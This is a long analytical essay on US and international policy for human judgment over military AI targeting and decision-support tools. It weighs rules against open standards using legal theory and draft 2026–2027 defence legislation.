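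Vagueness can also be unfair to the officer. If an officer who was never told how much checking was enough approves a strike after 20 seconds, and the building turns out to be a clinic, the decision will look indefensible in hindsight. Crootof describes a poorly trained person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on as a "human rubber stamp" and a likely scapegoat.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found a similar problem in civilian government. Of the 41 policies it reviewed, seven required "meaningful" oversight, but none defined the term. Green argued that such policies shift blame for an algorithm's failures from agencies and vendors to the front-line staff who operate it. In a strike, blame could likewise fall on the commander who gave final approval, even if the mistake began with a false label or a screen that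 hid the evidence. Jovana Davidovic, a military ethicist quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), holds developers responsible as well, because their decisions increasingly drive the outcome as systems become more autonomous.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person because policymakers never decided what that person was meant to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls one version of this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers worry about an algorithm, so they add a person and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. But a person may be there to correct errors, to slow things down or to take responsibility, and "appropriate judgment" does not specify which. These jobs need different working conditions. Someone who is there to catch false labels needs time and access to the images, while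 someone who is there to be accountable needs only to be identifiable by name and rank.

Defenders of open-ended standards can point to negligence law to answer the claim that nobody can prove a breach. Courts enforce "reasonable care" against drivers and surgeons every day without a list of required acts. They hear experts on what a competent surgeon would have done, and often consult professional guidelines. US military law has a similar offence, dereliction of duty, which covers negligent as well as wilful failure. The duty can come from a regulation, an order, a standard operating procedure or the custom of the service.

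Investigators can enforce a vague duty, so the strong version of the accountability objection is wrong. But negligence law works partly because an injured patient has a reason to sue, can obtain the hospital's records and can take the case to an outside judge. The family of someone who died in a foreign air strike has little prospect of any of this. The records are usually secret, and commanders usually appoint the investigators. Custom will also take time to form around new software. A written procedure would help because an investigator inside the army could cite it immediately.

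A concrete rule would not make every mistake punishable, however. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued in 2016 that requiring meaningful human control would make legal liability possible and so avoid an accountability gap. Crootof disagrees, because international criminal law requires somebody to have acted wilfully, and a well-trained operator can make an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon that then does something unlawful. She proposes a system of "war torts" to establish the state's fault and compensate victims. An officer who honestly believed a false label would be in much the same position as the operator in Crootof's example. A concrete rule would make it easier to discipline an officer for skipping a check, but an honest mistake would still not be a war crime.

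Concrete rules also have a weakness, since people can comply with them without thinking. Two officers can each click "confirm" within a second and fully satisfy a two-person rule. Green found in his review that token human involvement can satisfy a policy, which supports this reply as much as it supports the critics.

Some rules are harder to satisfy in this way. An officer who must record what the second source was and what it showed has to look at it or lie. Supervisors can also check whether people are paying attention. Airport security software, for example, inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray queue to test whether screeners notice them. An army could do the same with false targets, though it would have to keep them well away from real weapons.

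Green doubts that better wording is enough, because the evidence suggests that people often cannot provide the oversight that policies require. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, raise the same doubt about military policy, which tends to assume that human control is a meaningful safeguard. Green accepts that context-dependent standards can be appropriate, but would put more responsibility on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public would then review that case before the agency could adopt the tool.

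Under this approach, the army would have to show in a trial, before fielding a targeting tool, that officers catch false labels while working at the pace it expects of them. This is the best answer to the box-ticking problem because it requires evidence that the checking works, while a log records only that it took place. Public review would be difficult for a secret system, but a congressional committee could perhaps review it instead.

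### What the Red Cross asks for

The ICRC's 2025 submission treats autonomous weapons and decision support very differently. Its position is more specific than the call for a treaty on military AI that people often attribute to it.

| | Autonomous weapons | AI decision support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | New, legally binding international rules | 16 "preliminary recommendations", with no call for a treaty |
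| Exclusions | Weapons whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain; weapons that target people | Nuclear command and control; feeding target recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously |
| Limits on use | Only targets that are military by nature, away from civilians, with limits on time, area and number of engagements | Only tasks and settings for which the armed forces have tested and reviewed the tool |
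| Human part | Supervise, intervene and switch off, as far as feasible | Judge whether the attack is lawful, and check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence |

The wording of the recommendations on decision support varies in strength. Users "must" assess information from all sources reasonably available, developers "should" design screens that do not overwhelm people, and armed forces "should consider" how to keep their tactical patience. The ICRC regards some of this as already binding, because it reads the law of war as requiring a human to determine whether an attack is lawful. It also leaves open further legal instruments "where necessary".

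The ICRC's concern about automation bias comes partly from an expert consultation report it published with the Geneva Academy in 2024. According to the submission, the bias is especially strong under pressure and could lead someone to launch an attack based only on the software's output.

The ICRC has kept this distinction in its later appeals. According to the EurAsian Times, an ICRC delegate at the UN called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and separately urged states to preserve human control and judgment in military AI generally. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general renewed their call for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in August 2026.

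The ICRC's recommendations would not settle the argument between the two instructors. Phrases such as "reasonably available" and "sufficiently predictable" are standards, and the ICRC leaves each state to write the operating procedures that would make them precise. Its exclusions and its requirement to retest modified tools are much closer to rules.

### Statute, directive or guidance

The critics disagree about how binding the remedy should be. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic want both national law and a treaty, with outright prohibitions. They do not settle for clearer procedures because the 2023 directive's more specific development procedures, which imply that such development is permitted, may help the Pentagon build autonomous weapons faster.

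Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, both want Congress to act through the annual defence bill. The Center's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (October 2026) urged Congress to use the bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the Senate's draft only repeats the directive's phrase. Tsotniashvili, an expert interviewed by Small Wars Journal, said that codifying the directive is necessary but insufficient, and that oversight needs more specifics to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

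Rosen and Anderson-Samways would instead extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. This would bind the department but leave it free to change the text later. They want a specific person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They also want logs, human-readable records of the model's reasoning and mandatory legal reviews. An inspector could check for all of these. But their proposal would also require operators to review each AI-generated target "carefully" at every stage, and two inspectors could disagree about what "carefully" means, just as they do about "appropriate".

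Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) favours guidance. Its *AI for Military Decision Making* (April 2025) offers a framework for judging what decision-support tools can and cannot do, and practical precautions that commanders might take. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, gives one reason for such guidance. Developers have begun to advertise systems that act on battlefield data as well as analyse them, so a commander has to know which of these a particular product does.

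This kind of guidance would help an instructor immediately, but it would help an investigator much less, because a commander who ignores a suggestion has not breached a duty. A command could fix that by copying the important precautions into its standard operating procedures, without waiting for Congress or a treaty.

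## When rules work better than standards, for weapons and for decision support

A command that copies precautions into its operating procedures must choose which to fix in advance and which to leave to its officers' judgment. Legal theorists have studied this choice using examples about parks and drivers, but their tests also apply to a targeting staff.

### What drafters cannot foresee

Hart's best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he pointed out that the rule clearly covers a car or a bus, but its wording does not settle whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Guidelines on interpretation can reduce such doubts but cannot remove them, because they also consist of general words, so somebody still has to decide the unclear cases.

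Hart thinks more careful drafting would not help much, because drafters cannot foresee every combination of circumstances and so have not fully decided what they want. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet was worth the loss of buses, but not whether it was worth the loss of toy cars, because nobody had thought of toy cars. A drafter who fixes the meaning rigidly enough to cover them settles the question "in advance, but also in the dark".

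A rule that imagery must be no more than six hours old has the same limits. Suppose that a year after the rule is written, the software begins to sharpen blurred pictures by filling in likely detail. To decide whether a sharpened picture counts as "imagery", the staff must first decide how much invented detail the army will tolerate in a picture of a target, which the drafters never considered.

Hart thought that fixed rules work well where one easily recognised fact matters so much that few other circumstances change the answer. For example, people kill each other in very different situations, but legislators can still ban killing and list a few exceptions such as self-defence, rather than impose a general duty of "due respect for human life". Fixed rules also work where having everyone give the same answer matters more than what the answer is, as with which side of the road to drive on.

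By contrast, legislators cannot foresee all the dangers that drivers will face, or what each precaution would sacrifice, so they require reasonable care towards others and leave the courts to decide what that meant in each case. Stopping, looking and listening causes little delay at most junctions, for example, but the delay could be fatal if the driver is rushing a bleeding passenger to hospital. The drawback of this standard is that a driver may find out what it required only after breaching it.

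Hart also described a way to combine standards and rules. A legislature requires "safe systems" of work, an agency that knows the industry writes the specific rules, and penalties apply only after it has done so. An army could copy this by giving every headquarters a general duty to check AI recommendations and a deadline for writing its own procedures.

By Hart's test, some parts of a strike decision suit a rule much better than others. Armies keep no-strike lists of places, such as hospitals, that their forces may not attack. A rule suits these lists because a building's presence on the current list matters in nearly every case, and drafters can name the exceptions. It is much harder to write a rule for when expected civilian harm is excessive, since that depends on the value of the target, the people nearby and the alternatives, and none of these settles the answer alone.

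### Rules that cover too much or too little

A rule can also give the wrong result in a case its wording plainly covers. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered Hart with the example of some patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial (retold in Schauer 2008). The truck is a vehicle in any ordinary sense, but on a pedestal it disturbs nobody.

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, regards such misfits as normal because every rule is a generalisation. Legislators set a minimum driving age of 16 to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but the limit also stops some responsible 15-year-olds and lets through some reckless 17-year-olds. A rule is over-inclusive where it covers cases outside its purpose and under-inclusive where it misses cases within it. The six-hour limit on imagery is both, because a staff that follows it has to order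 new pictures of a runway that has been in the same place for 40 years, but may strike a market street using pictures taken before the stalls opened.

If officers may ignore the limit whenever they think new pictures are pointless, it is only a rule of thumb. On Schauer's account, the limit is a rule only if they treat it as a reason to act even when its purpose does not require them to.

An army might want this because officers who are free to depart from a rule also make mistakes, including mistakes about when it is safe to depart. Schauer compares a procedure expected to produce six mistakes in a thousand decisions with one expected to produce ten. The better procedure still produces six bad results, and anyone who looks at one of them will see how it could have been avoided. But a single bad result doesn't show that the other procedure would make fewer mistakes, so it isn't a good reason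 to reject the better one.

People on both sides of the military debate argue from single cases. If a launcher fired while a commander waited for a required second signature, the rule did harm in that case. But this does not show that officers who could skip the signature would make fewer mistakes over a whole campaign. Likewise, one bad strike under a vague standard does not show that a rule would have done better.

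Schauer thinks that whether rules work better than standards depends on who is deciding. An experienced staff with plenty of time may do better without rules. He adds that people may underestimate how likely they are to be wrong, so it can be reasonable to take the choice away from someone who feels sure. An analyst who has just watched software label 200 vehicles correctly probably feels sure that it will label the next one correctly.

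Rules also determine who holds power. In Schauer's example, a police officer who may ticket anyone driving faster than 55 miles an hour decides only how fast the car was going. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what speed is too fast and whom to excuse. "Appropriate judgment" likewise lets the reviewing officer decide how much checking is enough, even if the commander would have chosen a different amount.

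Schauer also describes something close to a default rule. He thinks American judges treat many legal rules as presumptions, which they follow unless there is "a reason of great strength" not to. They let a slightly bad result stand but not a terrible one. He acknowledges the objection that a judge might have to examine everything that bears on the case to know whether a strong enough reason exists, and then the rule would save no work. He tentatively answers that a quick look is enough, because the judge needs to notice only obvious reasons.

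An officer who must get a second confirmation would still notice a launcher raising its missile, but would not have to reconsider the rule for every parked lorry. The officer may depart from the rule when a reason is strong enough to outweigh it, but must always give the rule some weight.

### What a rule costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules and standards by their cost. The drafters of a rule have to study many situations in advance to work out what it should require in each kind of case. With a standard, everyone who has to comply works this out when acting, and a court or inspector works it out again afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to write and standards more to apply. If the same kind of case comes up often, an army has to work out what is required only once under a rule but repeatedly under a standard.

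The example below uses invented numbers in arbitrary units. "Expected error" is the average loss from wrong decisions, including both rejecting good targets and approving bad ones.

| | Rule | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing it | 100 | 10 |
| Applying it, per decision | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Expected error, per decision | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total after 50 decisions | 135 | 75 |
| Total after 150 decisions | 205 | 205 |
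| Total after 1,000 decisions | 800 | 1,310 |

The rule leads to costlier errors because it sometimes covers too much or too little. But it is so much quicker to apply that each decision costs 0.7 in total, against 1.3 under the standard. The rule costs 90 more to write and saves 0.6 per decision, so it is cheaper overall after 150 decisions.

Software updates can restart the count of decisions. If each update forces the army to rewrite both the rule and the standard in full, the rule is worth having only if it governs more than 150 decisions between updates. If the standard is vague enough to survive the update unchanged, the army pays 100 for a new rule and nothing for the standard, so the threshold rises to about 167 decisions.

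The result depends heavily on how well the rule fits. If the rule's expected error were 0.9 instead of 0.5, it would save only 0.2 per decision, and it would take 450 decisions to justify writing it. At an expected error of 1.1, the rule would save nothing, so no number of decisions would justify it.

Drafters can often make a rule fit its cases better by adding detail. Kaplow separates how complicated a requirement is from whether somebody settles its content before or after people act. Critics of rules sometimes compare a crude rule with a thoughtful standard and attribute the rule's problems to its being a rule rather than to its crudeness. A limit of six hours for a busy street and a month for a runway is still a rule. It takes more work to write than a single limit for both, but it gives the wrong result less often.

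The example adds errors together as if they were interchangeable, although one destroyed hospital is not equivalent to a few hundred delayed approvals. An army that counted only its own losses would also leave out most of the harm to civilians. If every error did four times as much harm as the example assumes, the rule would lose its advantage per decision. If errors did even more harm, the standard would always be better, because its errors are smaller in this example. If the rule produced the smaller errors, higher stakes would favour the rule. For decisions about killing people, then, choosing the kind of requirement that leads to fewer and less serious mistakes matters more than how quickly staff can apply it.

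The drawbacks of each would also change over time. Staff get faster at applying a standard as they build up cases. An enemy who learns that the rule accepts imagery for six hours may move its launchers every five, which makes the rule's errors more frequent.

### How advice differs from a weapon

After the directive's senior review, a weapon does much the same job for years. The rule in the example would break even after 150 decisions, which would take 75 years if officials reviewed two designs a year but one day at a headquarters that received 150 recommendations a day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that each round of the US air tasking cycle, the process for planning daily air missions, routinely handles hundreds of targets.

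This contrast concerns the approval of designs. When a fielded weapon is in constant use, its crew also face the same decision many times, such as whether to switch a missile defence to automatic mode. Kaplow's reasoning supports rules for these decisions too.

Requiring a person to choose each target is also a demanding rule for an autonomous weapon, because it forbids the weapon to do what it was designed to do. The same requirement is trivial for decision support, where somebody always approves the recommendation, even if only after a two-second glance. A careless review would always satisfy the rule, which makes it extremely under-inclusive in Schauer's terms. A useful rule for decision support would have to specify what the person must look at or find out before approving.

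A weapon fires at one time and place, but headquarters software affects a strike at many points. Bryan Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners used to want a way to strike a particular target, but now they also ask the software which targets to attack and what to attack them with. He said conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, who check one another. AI may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached a decision.

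The House's draft of the defence bill deals with this by covering systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions connected with the use of force. But "materially influence" is itself a standard. Suppose a program only changes the order of a list, and an analyst who reads from the top never reaches a vehicle in 300th place. Deciding whether the program materially influenced the strike takes judgment, much like Hart's question of whether a toy car counts as a vehicle.

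### How long each reviewer has

Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours. Twenty reviewers working nonstop would have 28,800 minutes between them, or 28.8 minutes per recommendation. But people cannot review targets for 24 hours without a break, and other arrangements leave much less time.

| Staffing | Time for each recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| 20 reviewers on duty for the full 24 hours | 28.8 minutes |
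| 20 reviewers who each work one eight-hour shift | 9.6 minutes |
| The same shifts, with two reviewers confirming each recommendation | 4.8 minutes per reviewer |
| One commander's post, filled around the clock, that approves everything | 86 seconds |

A two-person rule may therefore halve the time each person has for a check. If the 20 reviewers split the day into shifts, each check would last 4.8 minutes instead of 9.6, and the command would have to test whether two shorter checks catch more mistakes than one longer one.

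With eight-hour shifts and a minimum of ten minutes per check, 20 reviewers can clear at most 960 recommendations. The command then has to decide openly whether to find another reviewer or leave the remaining 40 targets unapproved. Under the open standard, the reviewers could quietly shorten each check instead.

But a flat minimum wastes time on easy cases. If 800 of the recommendations are easy and take four minutes each, the same 20 reviewers have 32 minutes for each of the 200 hard ones. Officers working under a standard can divide their time this way. A rule could also set a short check for easy cases and a long check for hard ones, provided that someone can tell them apart before the review begins. If the software sorts them, a mislabeled target may also get the shorter check.

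### The official arguments at a headquarters

The claim that context varies too much for rules is stronger for a headquarters tool as a whole than for most weapons. Users of decision-support software can build their own displays and rearrange the order of work, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, so few rules would suit every use. It is weaker for a single task, because a staff that handles hundreds of recommendations sees the same few kinds repeatedly.

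A command could investigate this by giving experienced officers a sample of past recommendations and asking how much checking each one needed. If their answers depended mainly on a few recorded facts, such as whether the target can move and whether people live nearby, drafters could put those facts into a rule. If the officers gave very different answers for targets with similar recorded facts, the case for a standard would be stronger.

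Technical change is a stronger objection to rules for decision support than to rules for weapons. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. Operators and engineers then improved the software together in small steps, and by 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting. A rule written after the first test would probably have needed several revisions by then.

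Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be loosening restrictions promptly as the tools improve. Still, a busy staff may make so many decisions between two updates to a tool that a rule saves more work than it took to write. To see whether the updates or the volume of decisions matters more, a command could count how many of last year's updates would have forced it to change a procedure, and how many decisions it made between those changes.

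How much freedom commanders need depends largely on the time available. US air planners normally have 72 hours between receiving guidance and the start of a day's missions, and they lock the target list 36 hours before the missions start. A second confirmation early in those 72 hours need not delay a strike. Unexpected targets go through a separate process that uses a small number of aircraft on call, and the argument for flexibility in that process is about as strong as it is for weapons. AI may make this distinction less clear. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope it will let commanders add targets after the list is locked.

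Records of when officers depart from a default rule would provide evidence on whether they need flexibility. The case for flexibility would be stronger if officers often had to depart from the rule and later review mostly supported their decisions, and weaker if they departed mainly when they were busy.

CNA objects that a fixed human step may not catch mistakes. For decision support, this objection is stronger when the step is the last approval, because the commander sees only what earlier steps have passed on. It applies equally to relying on the commander's unaided judgment and to requiring a signature. A command could learn where a required check helps most by planting errors at different stages and recording where people catch them.

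None of these differences strengthens the diplomatic reason for loose wording. That reason could matter if allies ran a shared targeting system and had to agree on procedures for it. Whether they could agree on specific checks would then be the evidence for or against it.

### The critics' arguments at a headquarters

The training problem grows with the number of people who have to apply the standard. When a few senior officials review one weapon, they can discuss what "appropriate" means. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in 2025 that Maven had 20,000 active users, most of whom will never meet. This strengthens the critics' argument, but the argument is fairly easy to test. Instructors at several commands could independently grade the same recorded decisions. Close agreement between their marks would indicate that officers share an unwritten understanding of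 the standard.

Passing a test shows less about decision-support software on its own than it does about a weapon, because a weapon is tested as a finished product with a known function, while headquarters staff may reorganise their work around the software a month after its test. This is a reason to test a staff and its software together, on one task. An evaluator could find out how often such tests are needed by checking whether the error rate in one headquarters predicts the rate in another.

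The worry that speed will weaken an open standard is considerably stronger for decision support. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could allocate aircraft to missions in minutes, and that with human review the step might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. Review would then take up most of the time, so a commander in a hurry would try to shorten it. They warn that leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgments need.

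With Maven, 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Much of the checking in the older process probably happened because so many people handled each target, so no policy had to require it. Staff numbers and review times over several years would show whether the pressure is real. If the volume of targets doubled and reviewers still had as long for each one, the critics' fear would look exaggerated.

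Having a person approve every strike makes it easier to hold someone accountable, but the mistake may have entered several steps earlier, which makes responsibility harder to assign. Investigators could review strikes already known to be mistaken and try to determine, from the logs alone, where the error began and whether anyone at that point had a definite duty to catch it. If they usually could, the present standard would be more enforceable than its critics think.

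Defenders of standards reply that people can satisfy a concrete rule without thinking. This reply is also stronger for decision support than for weapons, because reviewers who confirm hundreds of recommendations a day have many chances to fall into a habit. A fair test would give two groups the same workload, one following a rule and the other a standard, and compare how many errors each group catches.

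### Supplies, plans and targets

The answers also vary with what the software recommends. Ammunition resupply is one of the tasks that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose to hand partly to AI. Planners forecast how much each artillery unit will fire, collect reports of what it has left, place an order and arrange transport. The units' reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. With better data, software could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to approve at any time.

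Most of the errors here concern facts, and many come to light quickly. If a battery receives the wrong shells, it reports the mistake the same day. The army can therefore measure how well a rule works and correct it, which it often cannot do for strikes. Drafters could set a maximum age for stock reports and specify who must confirm them. In an example from air planning, software finds two available aircraft and pilots for a mission but has no record of whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile. A rule that no pilot can be scheduled without a confirmed qualification would solve this problem, and people would rarely want an exception.

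Some supply decisions still need judgment. If there are shells for only one of two batteries, somebody has to decide which one gets them, and that choice may determine which soldiers come under fire without support. A supply plan can also affect which targets an army can attack, so it is unclear whether the House's wording would cover the software that drew up the plan.

Course-of-action advice is nearly the opposite case. The software suggests, for example, whether to attack a bridge, go around it or wait. A headquarters that made four such decisions a month would take more than three years to reach 150, and no two would be much alike. Both of Hart's handicaps are severe. The drafters cannot foresee the situation, and the commander may not decide how many losses the bridge is worth until the choice arises.

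Judging afterwards whether the advice was wrong is also hard, since nobody can observe how the plan the commander turned down would have worked out. Kaplow's reasoning and Hart's both favour a standard for the substance of these decisions. Rules could still govern the procedure. A command might require the software to show at least two options with their main assumptions, or require the commander to write down a preliminary view before seeing the software's. Exercises could show whether commanders working under such rules reject bad advice more often.

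Target recommendations are numerous and many resemble each other, which favours rules. But errors can be fatal, and the army may never discover them, so it has trouble learning whether a rule fits.

Staffs have often kept their target lists in separate spreadsheets and slides, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that someone working from an old copy may attack a place that has since moved to the no-strike list. A rule requiring a check of the current no-strike list at the moment of approval would address this risk, and the software could run the check.

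A minimum confidence score would be much less reliable. Image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence, so the rule would let through the false labels that look most convincing. A requirement to compare the label with a second source would work better, as long as that source did not come from the same picture.

Other parts of the decision are hard to reduce to rules, however often they come up. A staff may weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage hundreds of times in a month, and the next case may still depend on something new, such as a family that has just moved into the building. Rules can require someone to check for the family and tell the commander the result, but the commander still has to decide whether the expected harm would be excessive.

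## Attempts to write concrete rules

In June 2026, the White House and members of Congress both began rewriting US policy on human judgment. Their drafts show which parts of the standard policymakers can make specific and which parts they still leave open.

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June, ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The yearly review is meant to account for "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, and to ensure that the AI the military adopts respects the chain of command. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revision appears to have been made public, so there is no new human-judgment wording to compare with the 2023 text. An inspector could check whether the department met the deadline, but the department could meet it without changing the directive's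 central sentence on human judgment.

Congress had already passed disclosure rules for the directive. The defence act for 2024 requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 act also requires the department to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive, giving its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected length of the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require a further report when a waiver outlasts that estimate. Most of these rules are concrete enough for a clerk to enforce by checking dates. They do not apply to headquarters software, which the directive does not cover and which therefore needs no waiver.

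### The House bill

The House and Senate versions of the 2027 defence authorisation act could change this. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The House and Senate committees had both reported their texts on 15 June. The two chambers still had to agree on one text, so the June versions are better evidence of what drafters can write than of what the law will be.

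Section 1524 of the U.S. House's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the committee reported it, would give the secretary one year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover AI used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". Weaponeering means choosing which munition to use on a target, and how many. In the missile launcher example, the revised policies would cover the software that nominated the launcher, chose the missile and recommended the strike, wherever that software runs. Bryan Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change".

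The section would require the secretary to "preserve existing human command responsibility" and to set up procedures that identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. It does not use the phrase "human judgment". An inspector could check the procedures by asking a headquarters for the names. The secretary would also have to set timelines for reviewing approved systems again. Twice a year until the end of 2032, the secretary would have to give Congress a report on which systems and uses the department had approved, restricted or suspended, information Congress has never had in such a list for decision support.

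The other elements are looser. The policies must contain "appropriate" requirements for auditability, "realistic and combat-effective" requirements for operator intervention, and testing and training "commensurate with" the risk. The word "appropriate" qualifies three of the nine elements. The training must promote "calibrated reliance" on AI, meaning people should trust the software about as much as its record deserves. This term describes an instructor's goal better than "appropriate judgment" does, and an evaluator could measure it by comparing how often officers accept good and bad recommendations. But the bill does not set how closely trust must match the software's record.

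Section 1524 is therefore mostly an order to the Pentagon to write rules. It resembles Hart's combination of a general duty with rules written by an agency, but it lacks penalties for breaking those rules. A secretary could comply, at least on paper, by meeting the demand for "appropriate requirements for auditability" with a policy requiring "appropriate audit". The committees would then have to notice the problem and object, which they could do at the briefing the bill provides.

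The bill sets a numerical target for deployment speed but none for any part of the human check. Section 1523 aims to get AI systems onto the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, though they must still meet existing testing requirements. Section 1524 requires procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after a material change to the software or its data. The House Armed Services Committee's May summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, calls for "rapid revalidation", which at least implies checking the changed system again. The June wording leaves that to the secretary's other requirements on validation and testing.

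Section 1502 may matter more to a targeting staff than any of this. It would create a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents, and its definition of an incident includes some plainly factual events, such as software failing to respond to an operator's command to disengage. If officials decided that an incident required a department-wide response, somebody would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before operational use continued. The section would also prohibit retaliation against people who report in good faith.

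If software labels a lorry as a missile launcher and an analyst spots the mistake, the false label might still count as an incident, because the definition also covers behaviour that "could have resulted in" significant unintended harm. The department would have to decide which false labels count. A busy headquarters could have to file dozens of reports a day if all of them did, but excluding them all would leave out the most common way for decision support to go wrong. The yearly report to Congress has another gap, because the bill requires a description of individual incidents only when they kill or injure American service members. If a false label led to a strike that killed a family, the strike would be included in the totals, and perhaps in the summary of trends, but the report would not have to describe it.

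### The Senate committee's version

The U.S. Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026), by contrast, puts much more of the policy into the statute. It keeps the directive's wording on human judgment. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and to design and use its systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

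The first of those duties, in the Senate wording, requires the department to make sure that people actually exercise judgment, whereas Directive 3000.09 requires only a design that *allows* them to. An investigator could use this requirement against a headquarters where officers routinely approved targets within two seconds. If an officer took 20 seconds, the investigator would still have to argue about what "appropriate" means.

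The committee tried to reduce that problem by listing required features. Operators must be able to supervise the systems, intervene, stop them and take manual control, and must receive adequate monitoring data. The systems must also record the data and logic behind target selection. Basumallik and colleagues say the committee's text has "an even more defined substantive floor" than the House text. They also note that it does not mention the directive's waiver, which leaves it unclear whether the deputy secretary could still set the requirements aside in an emergency. To meet the objection that such detail will go out of date, they suggest that the provision expire after one or two years unless Congress votes to renew it.

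The testing duties would fall on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent head of weapons testing. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The rule's effectiveness would depend on the staff who do the testing, and the office might have to do much more of it with far fewer people.

The firmest rule in the Senate text forbids the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", with no reference to what is appropriate or practicable. On Hart's reasoning, the drafters could write such an absolute rule because a nuclear launch matters so much that they could think of no circumstance that would justify letting AI decide on one. But the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, so its text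 would not stop software from helping to choose targets.

### Senator Kelly's bill, clause by clause

The committee took substantial parts of its text from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Kelly introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 4 June as S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill is short, and its hedges are easy to find.

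The bill replaces "appropriate levels of human judgment" with "ultimate human responsibility" and, unlike the directive, defines its central phrase. The phrase means that a commander or operator can exercise "informed human agency" to understand the situation in which the weapon operates, supervise or stop the weapon, and comply with the law. This is an improvement because an evaluator can test whether a person can stop a weapon. But "informed" needs a definition as much as "appropriate" did. Crootof predicted that states would have this problem when they tried to define meaningful human control.

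The general duty covers any autonomous weapon system "or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates, so it includes headquarters software. It is less clear whether the six design requirements that follow all cover such software, because three of them refer to a weapon system. For example, an operator must be able to supervise the weapon system and stop its use of force, but software that only ranks targets uses no force. The record-keeping requirement fits decision support more easily. It covers target selection data, decision logic and the operator's actions, and the records must be good enough for someone to review the engagement afterwards.

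| Subject of the clause | What an inspector could check | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervision, intervention and manual control | Whether the controls exist and work in a trial | Whether they were "appropriate given system design" |
| Records | Whether a given strike has a record of the data, the logic and the operator's actions | Whether a fuller record was "practicable" |
| Proficiency | Whether operators took tests in identifying targets by hand | How often is "regular" |
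| Retraining | Whether training followed each software update | How soon, and how much |
| Certification of weapons that can act unsupervised | Whether the testing director signed, and whether independent testers attacked the system | Whether the weapon "allows for ultimate human responsibility" |
| Retesting of those weapons | The dates of the update and of the test | Whether the update was "significant" |

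The rules in the right-hand column depend largely on two phrases. The first, "when appropriate given system design", qualifies the requirements on supervision, intervention and manual control. The drafters included it because some missiles cannot be recalled after launch, and a flat requirement to be able to stop every weapon would ban them. But the phrase makes the requirements partly circular. A contractor who leaves out the radio link operators need to intervene can then argue that intervention was not appropriate given the design. An exception for named kinds of munition would have allowed the missiles without letting contractors use that argument for other weapons.

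The second phrase, "to the maximum extent practicable", opens the list, so it applies to all six requirements, including the last, that systems operate in line with American law, international law and the rules of engagement. The law binds the armed forces regardless, so the phrase probably covers that requirement only by an accident of layout. The effect on records is more serious, because a contractor could argue that nobody can practicably record the decision logic of a large neural network in a form that a reviewer would understand. That may be true, but it is practicable to record the picture the officer saw, the label on it and the time of the click, and a clause listing those items would have left the contractor less room to avoid recording them.

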